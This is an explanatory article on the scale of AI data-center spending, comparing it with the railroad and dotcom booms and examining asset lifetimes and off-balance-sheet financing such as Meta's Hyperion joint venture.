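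Larson (2026) reports in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* that NERC, which monitors the grid's reliability, saw no region at high risk of power shortages in summer 2026, but that analysts expect data centers to strain the grid again by 2030. Most of the construction in Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast comes in the later years, so one calm summer is weak evidence that the grid can support it.

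Delays have started to reduce spending slightly. In October, Microsoft cut its expected capex for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. It will presumably spend most of the difference in 2027, which would leave the eight-year total almost unchanged.

Shortages of chips and memory have a less clear effect on spending. Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to AI chips, as a growing constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and dominate the high-bandwidth kind. A shortage reduces the number of racks that companies can install, but it also raises the price of each one. Spending as a share of GDP could therefore stay level or even rise while the money buys fewer gigawatts.

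Local opposition could do more harm than a shortage, since paying more may not win a permit. Kaul's account of the fall in AI shares suggests that investors took this risk seriously after the midterm elections. There is no good estimate yet of how many projects opposition will stop, but the share of planned data centers that developers abandon has varied between about 20% and 45% from year to year. Brandsaas and colleagues calculate that a rise from the usual 33% to 45% would lower investment by 18%. If Van Nieuwerburgh's spending for 2027–32 fell by that much, his eight-year average would drop from 3.6% of GDP to about 3%.

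### Would more efficient computing reduce spending?

AI developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing. Meta expects its AI model Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If every company managed that and AI use did not grow, most of the planned data centers would be unnecessary.

The usual reply, the rebound effect, isn't enough to support the forecast. People nearly always use more computing when it gets cheaper, but if the price of an AI task halves, customers have to buy more than twice as many tasks before they spend more in total. The same applies to power. Van Nieuwerburgh's September forecast has American capacity roughly quadrupling, which means growing about 26% a year. If efficiency improved tenfold in a year, usage would have to rise nearly thirteenfold to require that much new capacity.

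Recent sales suggest that usage is growing fast enough to keep the need for data centers from falling as software improves. Computing has become much cheaper per calculation, yet Google Cloud's sales rose by 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud services in that quarter. Amazon says its cloud division can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 capex guidance in October, despite its hopes for Muse.

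The test is not clean, however, because AI models also became more capable over the same period, so customers may be paying for better results rather than responding to lower prices. Cloud sales also include plenty of ordinary computing, and some of Google's growth may come from selling its own AI chips. Company guidance is only a forecast by managers of what customers will buy. Investors have doubts too. Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that Amazon's shares fell after its third-quarter results because its spending overshadowed the growth in its cloud business.

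The newsletter Import AI quotes a less encouraging estimate from economists, who find that the AI sector's output, adjusted for quality, is growing by about 2,600% a year while prices fall almost as fast, so revenue grows only moderately. If they are right, the rebound in usage is enormous, but falling prices cancel most of its effect on revenue. Companies pay for data centers with revenue, so a 27-fold increase in usage doesn't justify much new construction if customers' bills rise only a little.

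The cloud figures and this estimate may both be right, because computing is scarce now and sellers can charge more for it. Van Nieuwerburgh makes a similar point in remarks quoted by EconoTimes, that a shortage can keep prices attractive today, but we can't predict from it what prices will be once the data centers now under construction open.

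## Is the comparison with the railroads and the dotcom boom fair?

If Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast comes true, AI will take a larger share of GDP in an average year than the railroads did, though the railroads were bigger by some other reasonable measures. AI's lead over the "dotcom cycle" looks much wider partly because the 1.1% covers only telecom networks and leaves out most of the computers and software that businesses bought in the 1990s.

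In the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh ranks AI above five earlier American booms by spending as a share of GDP. His 2.24% for railroads is the average for 1870 through 1890, according to EconoTimes, and his 1.10% for telecom and fiber covers 1996 through 2003. On the Brookings podcast, as translated by 许, he added about 1.1% for highway building in the 1950s, 0.66% for canals and 0.5% for electrification. AI's 3.63% is 1.6 times the railroad figure and 3.3 times the telecom one.

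*The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage that describes AI as "dwarfing" these projects. That is reasonable for canals but too strong for railroads, especially as the AI figure is a forecast and the railroad figure is what companies actually spent.

### Where the historical figures come from

Van Nieuwerburgh gave the numbers behind the railroad estimate to the news service Stateline. Railroad construction cost $4.3 billion between 1870 and 1890, according to Henderson (2026) in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*. That is about $205 million a year, or 2.24% of GDP if GDP averaged $9.1 billion.

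An average of $9.1 billion is on the low side. By modern estimates, US GDP grew from about $8 billion to about $15 billion over those years. If it averaged $11 billion, the railroads' share falls to 1.9%. Part of the gap may come from averaging each year's share instead of dividing the totals, because companies built heavily in the early 1870s, when GDP was small. Official GDP statistics begin only in 1929, so any share calculated for the 1870s relies on economic historians' reconstructions, which differ.

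Henderson also converts the $4.3 billion into today's dollars and gets $173 billion, less than a quarter of what the hyperscalers will spend in 2026 alone. This conversion makes the railroads look small because it adjusts for inflation but not for economic growth. The share of GDP spent on the railroads would have equaled about $690 billion in 2025.

Other writers give much higher railroad figures. The essay *Financed Like Utilities* puts the boom of the 1880s near 6% of GDP, and some accounts go as high as 10–20% for the peak years. Neither fits a total of $4.3 billion. Five years of building at 10% of a $9 billion economy would have cost $4.5 billion, and a 6% share throughout the 1880s would have cost more than $6 billion in that decade alone. The 6% may describe a single year or include more than construction, but it can't be an average of the spending Van Nieuwerburgh measured.

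The telecom figure is harder to trace. The investor Tunguz made a similar comparison using an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond for telecom and a 1960 book by the economist Melville Ulmer for railroads. Van Nieuwerburgh may have used the same works, but the press reports of his figures don't name his sources.

As a rough check, company accounts show that listed telecom service companies increased their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion, or about 1.2% of GDP, in 2000, and then cut it sharply. That pattern would average roughly 0.8% of GDP over 1996–2003, which was Van Nieuwerburgh's figure in March. The 1.10% in the September draft probably includes more spending, for example by unlisted companies.

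### How the figures changed between drafts

Van Nieuwerburgh published a different set of historical averages in March.

| Boom | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI (forecast) | 2.8% | 3.63% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–90) | 2.24% (1870–90) |
| Highways | 1.6% (1956–73) | 1.1% |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–25) | 0.5% |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
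| Canals | not included | 0.66% |

Both drafts rank AI first and railroads second, but they rank the others differently. In the March draft, spending on highways was twice that on telecom as a share of GDP, while in the September draft the two were level. Electrification fell from fourth place in March to last in September.

The percentage by which AI spending's share of GDP exceeds the railroads' also grew, from about 17% to 62%, mostly because the AI forecast is higher. Van Nieuwerburgh's October update, which puts AI spending at about 3.2% of GDP, would reduce the gap to roughly 43%.

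The later starting year cannot easily explain the lower railroad figure. Dropping 1865–69 would lower the average from 2.4% to 2.24% only if those five years had averaged about 3% of GDP. That is unlikely, since companies laid much less track right after the Civil War than in the early 1870s. Van Nieuwerburgh therefore probably changed his data or definition as well as his dates.

The estimate for electrification halved in six months, a century after the event, so it must depend heavily on what the researcher decides to count. Van Nieuwerburgh told Klein on the podcast that the historical estimates do not all use the same basis, that some of the periods are very distant, and that he was not claiming precision. He claimed only that the AI boom is very large and will affect the whole economy. The figures are good enough to support that claim and to show that AI is on course to exceed electrification,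 but not to show that it will be seven times as large.

### Which years to compare

The railroad average covers 21 years, including two building booms and the slump between them, when companies laid little track. The AI average covers eight years, and the forecast includes no slump. It begins as spending takes off and ends in 2032, when spending would be at its highest.

The busiest single years of the two booms would be about the same size if AI spending follows the rising path described earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh said on the podcast that railroad investment passed 4% of GDP in some years, and on that path AI spending would pass 4% around 2029 and finish at about 4.6%. A Columbia Business School article based on the March draft called AI's 2.8% larger than the railroad boom "at its peak", which is wrong if railroad investment did pass 4%.

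Total spending was also higher for the railroads. Their yearly shares of GDP over 21 years add up to 47% of one year's GDP, compared with 29% for AI over eight years and 9% for telecom. AI would need another 1.4% of GDP a year from 2033 through 2045 to match the railroads over 21 years. That is likely if AI is profitable, because owners will keep replacing their chips, but unlikely otherwise.

So far, AI spending has not matched even the railroads' average. The hyperscalers' worldwide capex for 2025 and 2026 averages about 1.9% of US GDP. SBI Mutual Fund's statement that AI outranks the railroads will become true only if spending keeps rising.

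The telecom period is a better match for the AI period because both last eight years. However, the telecom average includes the collapse in spending after 2000. A similar collapse before 2032 would lower the AI average too, but the forecast doesn't include one.

### Trains and chips

Van Nieuwerburgh's railroad figure covers track, bridges and stations but not locomotives, passenger cars or freight cars. His AI figure includes the chips. He said on the podcast that the railroad estimate might be slightly too low because it leaves out the trains.

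The railroad average would reach 3.63% of GDP only if trains had cost 62% as much as all the construction. If they had cost a quarter as much as the construction, the average would be 2.8%, and the AI figure would be 30% higher than that instead of 62% higher.

Excluding equipment from both totals moves AI spending from above railroad spending to below it. Buildings and power infrastructure make up just under a third of the cost of a data center campus. Applying that proportion to the whole forecast gives about 1.15% of GDP a year, roughly half the share spent on railroad construction.

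Adding the cost of trains is fairer than excluding equipment for comparing total spending in each boom, because railroads need trains just as data centers need chips. The figures without equipment are more informative about what a boom leaves behind, since buildings and track outlast chips and trains.

The comparison may also understate AI spending relative to railroads, because historical series of railroad investment often include the cost of replacing worn-out rails. If Van Nieuwerburgh's railroad data do, the matching figure for AI is the 4.0% that includes replacement chips.

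### What the dotcom figure leaves out

Most readers would take "dotcom cycle" to include the servers, office computers and software that companies bought in the late 1990s, as well as telecom networks. In the US national accounts, business investment in information-processing equipment and software was close to 5% of GDP in 2000. On that measure, the dotcom boom at its peak was larger than the AI boom will be on average.

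That measure is too broad for a fair comparison. It includes photocopiers, medical instruments and payroll software, much of which businesses would have bought without a boom. Computers and communications equipment alone came to a little over 2% of GDP in 2000. Furman's figure of 2.5% for the third quarter of 2026 covers the same two categories plus data center construction. On this basis, the current boom is slightly larger than the dotcom boom at its peak, whereas SBI Mutual Fund's percentages suggest that it will be more than three times as large.

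The gap would widen if the forecast came true. Furman's figure includes ordinary purchases worth about 1.2% of GDP. Adding these to Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6% gives nearly 5%, a little more than twice the comparable level in 2000.

The American fund company Vanguard avoids some of these problems by measuring how many percentage points investment rises after a boom begins, which excludes the ordinary spending that was already there. On Vanguard's chart, the railroads and car manufacturing after the Second World War both peak at about 1.3 points near the fifth year, and telecom peaks at about 1.2 points. AI has reached about 1.1 points between its third and fourth years, slightly above the 1.0 that Vanguard forecast in December 2025 for the fourth year.

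Vanguard's results suggest AI investment has been growing unusually fast but is not yet unusually large. Under Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast, it would far exceed the earlier booms on this measure as well, because spending would have to rise by several percentage points of GDP from its starting level.

### What happened after the earlier booms

In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not find enough buyers for the Northern Pacific Railroad bonds it was selling. By the end of November, 55 American railroads had failed, and another 60 had failed by the next September. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) describes the result as a five-year depression.

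Companies later resumed building, and another crash came in 1893. By mid-1894, nearly a quarter of the country's track belonged to railroads in receivership, meaning a court had appointed someone to run each company while its creditors waited to learn what they would get back. *Financed Like Utilities* counts hundreds of bankrupt railroads across the two panics.

Many of the investors who lost money on the railroads lived in Europe. Mark Higgins, who wrote a history of American finance, told Henderson that most railroad capital in the 1800s was foreign. He said that after each panic, Americans bought the distressed railroads and made money because they knew which ones were good.

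Most of the track stayed in use under new owners, and farmers and manufacturers kept shipping goods on it after the original investors had lost everything. The network grew from about 53,000 miles in 1870 to nearly 200,000 in 1900, despite both crashes.

The telecom boom was based on a mistaken forecast of demand. In the late 1990s, companies justified new fiber by claiming that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. That was still very fast growth, but it was too slow to fill the new network, and in 2002 only 2.7% of the fiber was in use.

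The telecom companies had borrowed heavily to build their networks. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and the much larger WorldCom followed in July. *Financed Like Utilities* puts the losses from the telecom bust at about $2 trillion. An investor from Singapore bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, although its network had cost many billions to build. Buyers of other networks often paid around a tenth of the original cost.

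Because the new owners had paid so little for the networks, they could rent out capacity cheaply and still make a profit. Video streaming and cloud computing later grew on that fiber. The telecom companies that built it were right that people would eventually need it, but they lost their money because their loans came due before the customers arrived.

Infrastructure builders can also miss out on most of the gains even when demand arrives on time. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* explains how this happened with electricity. Electric motors made factories far more productive by letting them rearrange their floors and eventually run assembly lines. But utilities charged regulated rates per kilowatt-hour, so a highly innovative factory paid the same rate as any other, and most of the gain went to manufacturers and their customers. Railroads eventually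 faced similar limits on what they could charge.

AI companies have more freedom in pricing because no regulator sets the price of computing, and a company that owns both a data center and an AI model can charge for finished work instead of the electricity or computing behind it. Competition could still hold prices down as effectively as regulation did.

Not every infrastructure boom ends in mass bankruptcy. Governments paid for the interstate highways out of taxes, so there were no shareholders or private lenders to ruin. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in his March draft that booms in which companies expand quickly and take on more and more debt often lead to financial stress if demand disappoints or borrowing becomes harder. In the September draft, which Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) quotes, he wrote that distress is not imminent and that strong growth in AI use could support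 the new data centers.

The railroad and telecom busts are strong evidence that a useful technology can ruin the people who fund it. They are weaker evidence of how likely this is with AI, because there are only two cases and writers remember them for ending badly.

### How long the assets last

AI differs most clearly from the earlier booms in how quickly its assets lose value. The table gives approximate figures for typical working lives, which heavy use or a change in technology can shorten.

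| Asset | Typical working life |
|---|---|
| Railroad embankments, bridges and tunnels | a century or more |
| Steel rails | several decades |
| Fiber-optic cable | 25 years or more |
| Data center buildings | 25–40 years |
| AI chips | about 5 years |

The most expensive work in the railroad and telecom booms, such as cutting a route through hills or burying a cable, did not have to be repeated. Some parts did need replacing. Iron rails on busy lines could wear out within ten years, and telecom companies had to replace the electronics at the ends of their cables. In a data center, by contrast, about two-thirds of the money goes into short-lived equipment.

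A campus therefore has to earn its money back quickly. If the $5.6 billion of equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's example lasts five years and the other $2.6 billion lasts thirty, the campus loses about $1.2 billion in value a year, or 15% of its cost. A railroad or cable of the same price that lasted thirty years would lose about $270 million a year.

These sums depend on how long AI chips keep earning money, which nobody knows yet because companies have been buying them on this scale for only a few years. Company accounts give one indication, since a company has to spread the cost of a machine over the period it expects to use it. In 2025, Amazon shortened that period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the speed of change in AI, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic and that the hyperscalers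 were overstating their profits.

Rental markets have so far supported the longer estimates. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in late 2025 that its Nvidia A100s, a chip introduced in 2020, were fully booked. But computing was scarce at the time, and customers who cannot get new chips will pay for old ones. There might be little demand for the same chips in a glut.

Chips usually become uneconomic before they stop working, because newer ones do more calculations with the same electricity. Suppose a data center can draw only 100 MW and a new generation of chips does three times as much work per watt. Every old rack then uses power that could produce three times the output, so the owner may gain by replacing it even if it still earns a profit. Owners therefore tend to retire chips sooner when power is scarce, and keep them longer when new chips are hard to get.

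In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh compares loans against AI chips with loans against aircraft, which lenders have made for decades. He considers the chips riskier collateral because they have a shorter economic life and their value depends on how AI models develop and on demand for computing.

Buildings can become outdated too. Racks of ordinary servers often drew 5–10 kilowatts and needed only air cooling, whereas AI racks can draw well over 100 kilowatts and increasingly need liquid cooling. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, many existing data centers cannot take AI racks without extensive work. If rack power keeps climbing, some of the buildings going up now may have the same problem long before they are thirty years old. The grid connection should hold its value better, because new projects wait so long for one.

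An AI bust would therefore leave less behind than the telecom bust did. Unused fiber could lie in the ground for ten years and still carry traffic when customers came. If demand for AI arrived five years late, the owners would still have buildings, substations and grid connections, but they would have to replace most of the computing equipment.

Fiber hardly wears out, so the glut after 2000 held down prices for years. A glut of AI chips would clear faster, which would help the companies that survived it. If owners stopped buying replacements, roughly a fifth of the chips would reach the end of their useful lives each year.

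If demand holds up, replacing short-lived chips becomes a permanent expense. Equipping 183 GW costs about $5.1 trillion at 2025 prices, so replacing the equipment every five years would cost about $1 trillion a year. That would be around 2.5% of GDP in 2032, slightly more than the share spent on building the railroads in an average year.

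## Who pays for the data centers, and why do they borrow?

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for nearly all their data centers with cash from their businesses. In 2024 their capex used about half of their operating cash flow, which is the cash a company earns before it pays for new investment. Over the latest four quarters it used 95%, according to Furman's *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh projects that 2026 will be the first year in which the five companies' capex exceeds their operating cash flow.

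That projection looks safe. Furman's four quarters still include the last quarter of 2025, when capital spending was far lower than it is now, so the share should rise once the last quarter of 2026 replaces it.

Borrowing paid for about 9% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. A third of this year's $800 billion in capex would be roughly $270 billion.

These companies have other uses for their cash, so they started borrowing heavily before capex had used it up. Suppose a company brings in $100, spends $95 on data centers and borrows $32. It has $37 left to pay dividends, buy back shares, repay old loans or invest in AI developers. Some of the borrowing is therefore a choice, since a company could pay its shareholders less instead.

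### Why borrow at all?

In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) described the move from cash to debt in *Financing the AI boom*, written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The big technology companies had long carried less debt than other American firms, so they had room to borrow. Debt also lets a company spread the cost of a data center over the years the center earns money. Selling new shares instead dilutes the existing owners and depends on a volatile market. By October, Eren (2026) reported in *Building AI on credit*, also for the BIS, that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing a rising share of AI capital spending.

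Borrowing is expensive for some companies in the boom. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy the Nvidia chips it rents out, has sold bonds paying 9.6% interest that now yield about 15%. Insuring $10 million of its debt against default costs about $1.2 million a year. The same insurance on Oracle, which is borrowing heavily to build data centers for the AI developer OpenAI, costs about $300,000, roughly four times as much as a year ago.

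AI developers depend on the hyperscalers' credit as well as their buildings. In March, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh judged that they could not have supported financing on this scale alone. A hyperscaler can sign a long lease that satisfies the lender, and then sell computing to the developer. The lender then relies on the hyperscaler to pay, which in turn relies on payment from the developer. Myers West said in Senate testimony in June, in *AI and the American Dream*, that OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft.

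### Where the money comes from

The hyperscalers' own bonds are the easiest source of funding to count. The companies sold more than $100 billion of them in 2025, most maturing in over five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). By May 2026 they had sold another $136 billion, according to the bond manager PIMCO. Buyers take little risk on any single data center, because the company owes them the money whether or not the data center earns anything.

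Other companies borrow for AI too. Morgan Stanley counted about $236 billion of AI-related debt sales worldwide in the first five months of 2026 and forecast $570 billion for the year, according to the Danish newsletter Ugebrev.dk. Borrowers would roughly reach that total by keeping up the pace of the first five months, about $47 billion a month. Morgan Stanley expected borrowing to speed up, so its forecast may prove too low.

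Banks usually lend for construction and expect repayment within a few years, when the building is open and long-term investors take over. The banks bear the risk that the project runs late or that no one will refinance it. Competition for these loans has been strong. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) described a borrower who wanted a loan for 150% of the construction cost. The request had some basis, because a signed lease can make a finished building worth more than it cost. But a developer with such a loan would have no money of its own at stake.

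Private credit means loans made by investment funds rather than by banks or through public bond markets. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these funds had lent over $200 billion to AI companies, almost 8% of all their loans. The average loan was $169 million and ran for 4.7 years. A data center campus costs far more than that, and the data also cover "big data" and cloud companies, so much of the $200 billion probably went to software firms rather than data centers. An analysis published by the University of Chicago's business school also uses $200 billion for private credit, but its author calls the figure an estimate.

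The funds' investors bear the first losses on these loans. Banks also have some exposure because they lend to the funds. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites a Financial Stability Board estimate of about $220 billion in bank credit lines to private credit, including undrawn amounts, and commercial estimates of $270–500 billion. The funds lend to many industries, so only part of this money finances AI.

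A hyperscaler can also rent a data center. A developer or real estate company puts up the building, borrows most of the cost and uses the rent to repay its lenders. The tenant owes rent until the lease ends, even if it no longer needs the space. After the lease ends, the owner and its lenders bear the risk that nobody else wants the space. Private equity firms supply some of the owners' money, and put $45 billion into data center deals in 2025, according to Myers West.

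Some lenders package data center loans or rents into securities and sell them to investors. Sales of asset-backed securities tied to data centers rose from about $1 billion in 2018 to $14 billion in 2025, and have reached $11 billion so far in 2026, according to CommercialSearch's *What Hyperscaler Growth Means for Data Center REITs*. Sales of similar securities backed by commercial mortgages came to another $11 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that lenders who plan to sell a loan have less reason to check it carefully, and he cites early evidence that this is happening with data center mortgages.

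Loans backed by chips are newer and, because chips age so fast, riskier. Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, according to Chicago Booth. Lenders protect themselves by making these loans shorter and requiring the borrower to pay down the whole debt over the term, so that it shrinks as the chips age. Sometimes the chip maker also reduces the lender's risk. In a $6.3 billion deal in September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy, through early 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. This made CoreWeave's chips better collateral, but it left Nvidia exposed to a fall in demand for its own product.

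| Source | Who bears the risk | Recent amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | Bondholders, if the whole company cannot pay | $136 billion sold from January to May 2026 |
| Bank loans | Banks | $700–800 billion on Van Nieuwerburgh's rough estimate, October 2026 |
| Private credit | The funds' investors, and banks that lend to the funds | About $200 billion outstanding, 2026 |
| Leases from developers | The tenant during the lease, the owner and its lenders afterwards | $822 billion of future rent, May 2026 |
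| Asset-backed and infrastructure securities | The investors who buy them | About $60 billion, 2026 |
| Loans backed by chips | Lenders, and sometimes the chip maker | About $35 billion, 2026 |

These amounts should not be added together, because some are sales in a given period, others are totals outstanding, and the rent in the fourth row will repay some of the loans in the other rows.

The mix of borrowing has changed quickly since 2025, when Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9 trillion of data center spending for 2025–28. It expected debt to supply about 40% of that: $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from securities. In the first 17 months of that period, the hyperscalers alone sold more than $230 billion of bonds, although some of that may have replaced older debt. The private credit forecast now looks high, because Aldasoro and colleagues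 expect private credit to AI companies to reach only $300–600 billion by 2030.

A 60–40 split between equity and debt also understates how much of the buildings' cost is borrowed. The hyperscalers tend to pay for chips themselves, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power infrastructure. If the owner of the $8.2 billion campus described earlier pays cash for the $5.6 billion of equipment and borrows 75% of the other $2.6 billion, the debt is only 24% of the cost of the campus but 75% of the cost of the part that secures the loan. Van Nieuwerburgh considers 70–80% typical for that part.

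### Meta's Hyperion project

Hyperion, a campus of about 2 GW in Louisiana, is the best-documented example of this kind of financing. Meta owned the whole project at first, then sold 80% to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion and kept 20%. The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) also reports this split. 许 writes that Meta sold 20%, which is an error.

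In October 2025 the joint venture, Beignet, raised $27 billion of debt against assets of about $30 billion. It borrowed through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), separate legal entities set up to own one project and carry its debt. If Meta or Blue Owl went bankrupt, the SPVs should prevent that company's other creditors from claiming the data center. The rating agency Standard & Poor's gave the debt an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

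Debt therefore funds 90% of the venture's assets, a share called its leverage. The remaining equity is about $3 billion. This is consistent with the $2.5 billion Blue Owl paid for 80% of the equity, which values all of it at $3.1 billion. Meta's own leverage at the end of 2025 was 25% using the accounting value of its equity and 4% using its market value.

The $30 billion almost certainly doesn't include the chips. It comes to $15 billion per GW, close to the $13 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for buildings and power infrastructure. At his prices, filling 2 GW with computing equipment would cost another $56 billion. If Meta pays for the equipment itself, the $27 billion of debt will be a little under a third of the campus's full cost, and it will finance the parts that last longest.

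Meta will be the campus's only tenant. The lenders wanted 20 years of reliable rent, but Meta wanted to be able to leave if its needs changed. The deal therefore uses five successive four-year leases, running from 2029, when the campus is due to open, to 2049, when the debt matures. Each time a lease ends, Meta can give up all or part of the campus.

To protect the lenders, Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves, the venture puts the buildings up for sale, and Meta pays any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the buildings sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. According to Shaping Tomorrow, the actual guarantee is for $28 billion.

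### Why neither obligation appears as a liability

Meta doesn't count the venture's $27 billion as its own debt because it holds only a minority stake. Its remaining obligations are the rent and the guarantee, which American accounting rules treat separately.

A tenant records a lease as a liability when the lease begins, so Meta will record nothing until 2029, when it will record four years of rent. It has to include the later leases only if it is reasonably certain to renew them, and a payment under the guarantee only if that payment is probable. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the threshold for both at a likelihood of about 70%.

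Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60% chance it will renew in 2033 and a 40% chance it will leave. Renewal is not certain enough for Meta to record the next lease, and leaving is not likely enough for it to record the guarantee. The same is true whenever the chance of renewal is between 30% and 70%. Meta must either renew or leave, but its balance sheet includes neither the lease nor the guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum".

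His claim that one of the two liabilities is certain to arise is slightly too strong, because Meta pays nothing if it leaves and the buildings sell for more than the guaranteed minimum. But Meta is most likely to leave when it has more computing capacity than it can use. Other companies may also have too much then, so the guarantee would probably cost Meta the most at that point.

### What Meta pays and what it gains

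Beignet issued its debt at a yield of 6.58%. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the same amount in its own name for at least one percentage point less. On $27 billion, the difference is at least $270 million a year.

Over the 20 years of leases, this comes to $5.4 billion, in line with his estimate of more than $5 billion. The total depends on when the venture repays the debt. The extra interest is about $6.5 billion if the venture repays nothing until the end of the roughly 24-year term, and about $4.9 billion if it pays only interest until 2029 and then repays the debt in equal yearly installments. Meta bears this cost because the venture sets the rent high enough to cover it.

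A credit rating one notch lower usually adds far less than a percentage point to a borrower's interest rate. Lenders presumably wanted the rest as compensation for the complicated structure, the construction risk and the chance that the guarantee will be harder to enforce than an ordinary bond.

In return, Meta keeps a large debt off its balance sheet, which helps protect its credit rating. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the main benefit is to its share price. Investors value Meta as a fast-growing software company, and they might pay less for its shares if it looked more like an owner of expensive infrastructure. Meta was worth roughly $1.6 trillion at the end of 2025, so preventing a 0.3% fall in its share price would cover $5 billion of extra interest.

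In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh says the gain far outweighs the cost, but he doesn't estimate the gain. It could be small, since Hyperion's terms are public and professional investors can add the obligations back themselves. Meta can also leave every four years, which would have some value even if it didn't care how its balance sheet looked. The guarantee removes much of that value because it could make leaving very expensive.

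### How much is off the balance sheet?

Hyperion is one of many such deals. Bankers told Insurance Journal (2026) that off-balance-sheet debt was becoming the standard choice for AI data centers, typically with a hyperscaler as minority owner and long-term tenant.

The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments by the hyperscalers in early 2026, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. Most of that $660 billion is off the balance sheets because the companies have signed leases on buildings that are not ready yet, not because of a guarantee like Hyperion's. According to Shaping Tomorrow, the $660 billion was equal to 113% of the five companies' debt as Moody's measures it, so counting it all as debt would more than double the total.

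PIMCO more recently counted $822 billion of future lease obligations in company filings from spring 2026. This figure probably corresponds to Moody's $660 billion rather than the $970 billion. If so, the total grew by about a quarter within a few months.

Both comparisons overstate the burden somewhat. PIMCO's figure adds up many years of rent as if a dollar due in 2040 were worth as much as a dollar today. If the companies paid the $822 billion in equal amounts over 15 years, it would be worth about $570 billion now at an interest rate of 5%. They will also get to use the buildings. But they can't easily get out of paying the rent, so it limits their choices much as debt does.

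The largest and least certain estimate comes from Van Nieuwerburgh. According to 许, he said on the Brookings podcast in October that, by his preliminary count, lenders had provided about $1.4 trillion to structures of this kind, with banks holding $700–800 billion of it.

The $1.4 trillion figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the industry. US data centers now open or under construction total about 93 GW. At $13 billion per GW, their buildings and power infrastructure would cost about $1.2 trillion, and the hyperscalers paid for many of them in cash. For $1.4 trillion to be right, it would have to include data centers abroad, loans for equipment, or money that lenders have promised but not yet paid out. The mismatch suggests that nobody has a reliable total.

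### Is this a sound way to borrow?

The case for this borrowing starts with the tenants' finances. The hyperscalers all have investment-grade ratings, and most make very large profits. Hyperion's lenders would probably lose money only if Meta couldn't or wouldn't meet its guarantee, not merely if it needed the campus less than it expected.

The debt also lasts about as long as the leases. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investment vehicles bought long-term mortgages with loans they had to renew every few weeks or months, and they collapsed when lenders refused. Hyperion's owners don't have to find new lenders before 2049. Deals like this have made one critic, the analyst Arun, less worried about a large amount of data center debt falling due at once, according to PREA Quarterly (2026), a magazine for real estate investors.

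Furman adds that lenders are being careful. Hyperion paid an interest rate 2¼ percentage points higher than the US government's, and weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave pay much more. He worries most about loans that everyone believes are safe, and few people believe AI debt is safe.

Aldasoro and colleagues found less sign of caution in private credit. Funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. The BIS economists contrast this with the very high share prices of AI companies and conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. But a lender gets only its interest however well a company does, while a shareholder can make many times the original investment. A risky company with a small chance of enormous profits could therefore reasonably have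 both expensive shares and ordinary loan terms. The study's data also end before most of the borrowing in 2026.

The main objection to this financing is that it makes debt hard to see. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but are mostly absent from company balance sheets. An investor who looked only at Meta's reported leverage would miss a project with 90% leverage that depends on rent from Meta. In her testimony, Myers West argued that SPVs hide the companies' financial health and the risk to the wider financial system.

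Long-term debt can also be mismatched with the assets it pays for. Arun still worries about chips losing their value before their leases end. Even at Hyperion, where the debt pays for buildings, lenders are relying on a campus designed in 2025 still being useful in 2049. Private credit loans have the opposite problem. Their average term is under five years, so many will need refinancing while the buildings are still fairly new.

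The two cases are compatible. Hyperion's debt can be fairly safe for its lenders because Meta has given a guarantee that its balance sheet doesn't include. The more protection lenders get from such guarantees, the less reliable a hyperscaler's reported debt is as a measure of what it would owe in a downturn.

Van Nieuwerburgh suggests changing the rules so that companies have to disclose more about their guarantees and their options to leave, though he does not accuse Meta of breaking any existing rules. He also wants regulators to record who owns each large data center, who lent the money and who has to pay if demand falls short.

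## Does AI borrowing raise interest rates?

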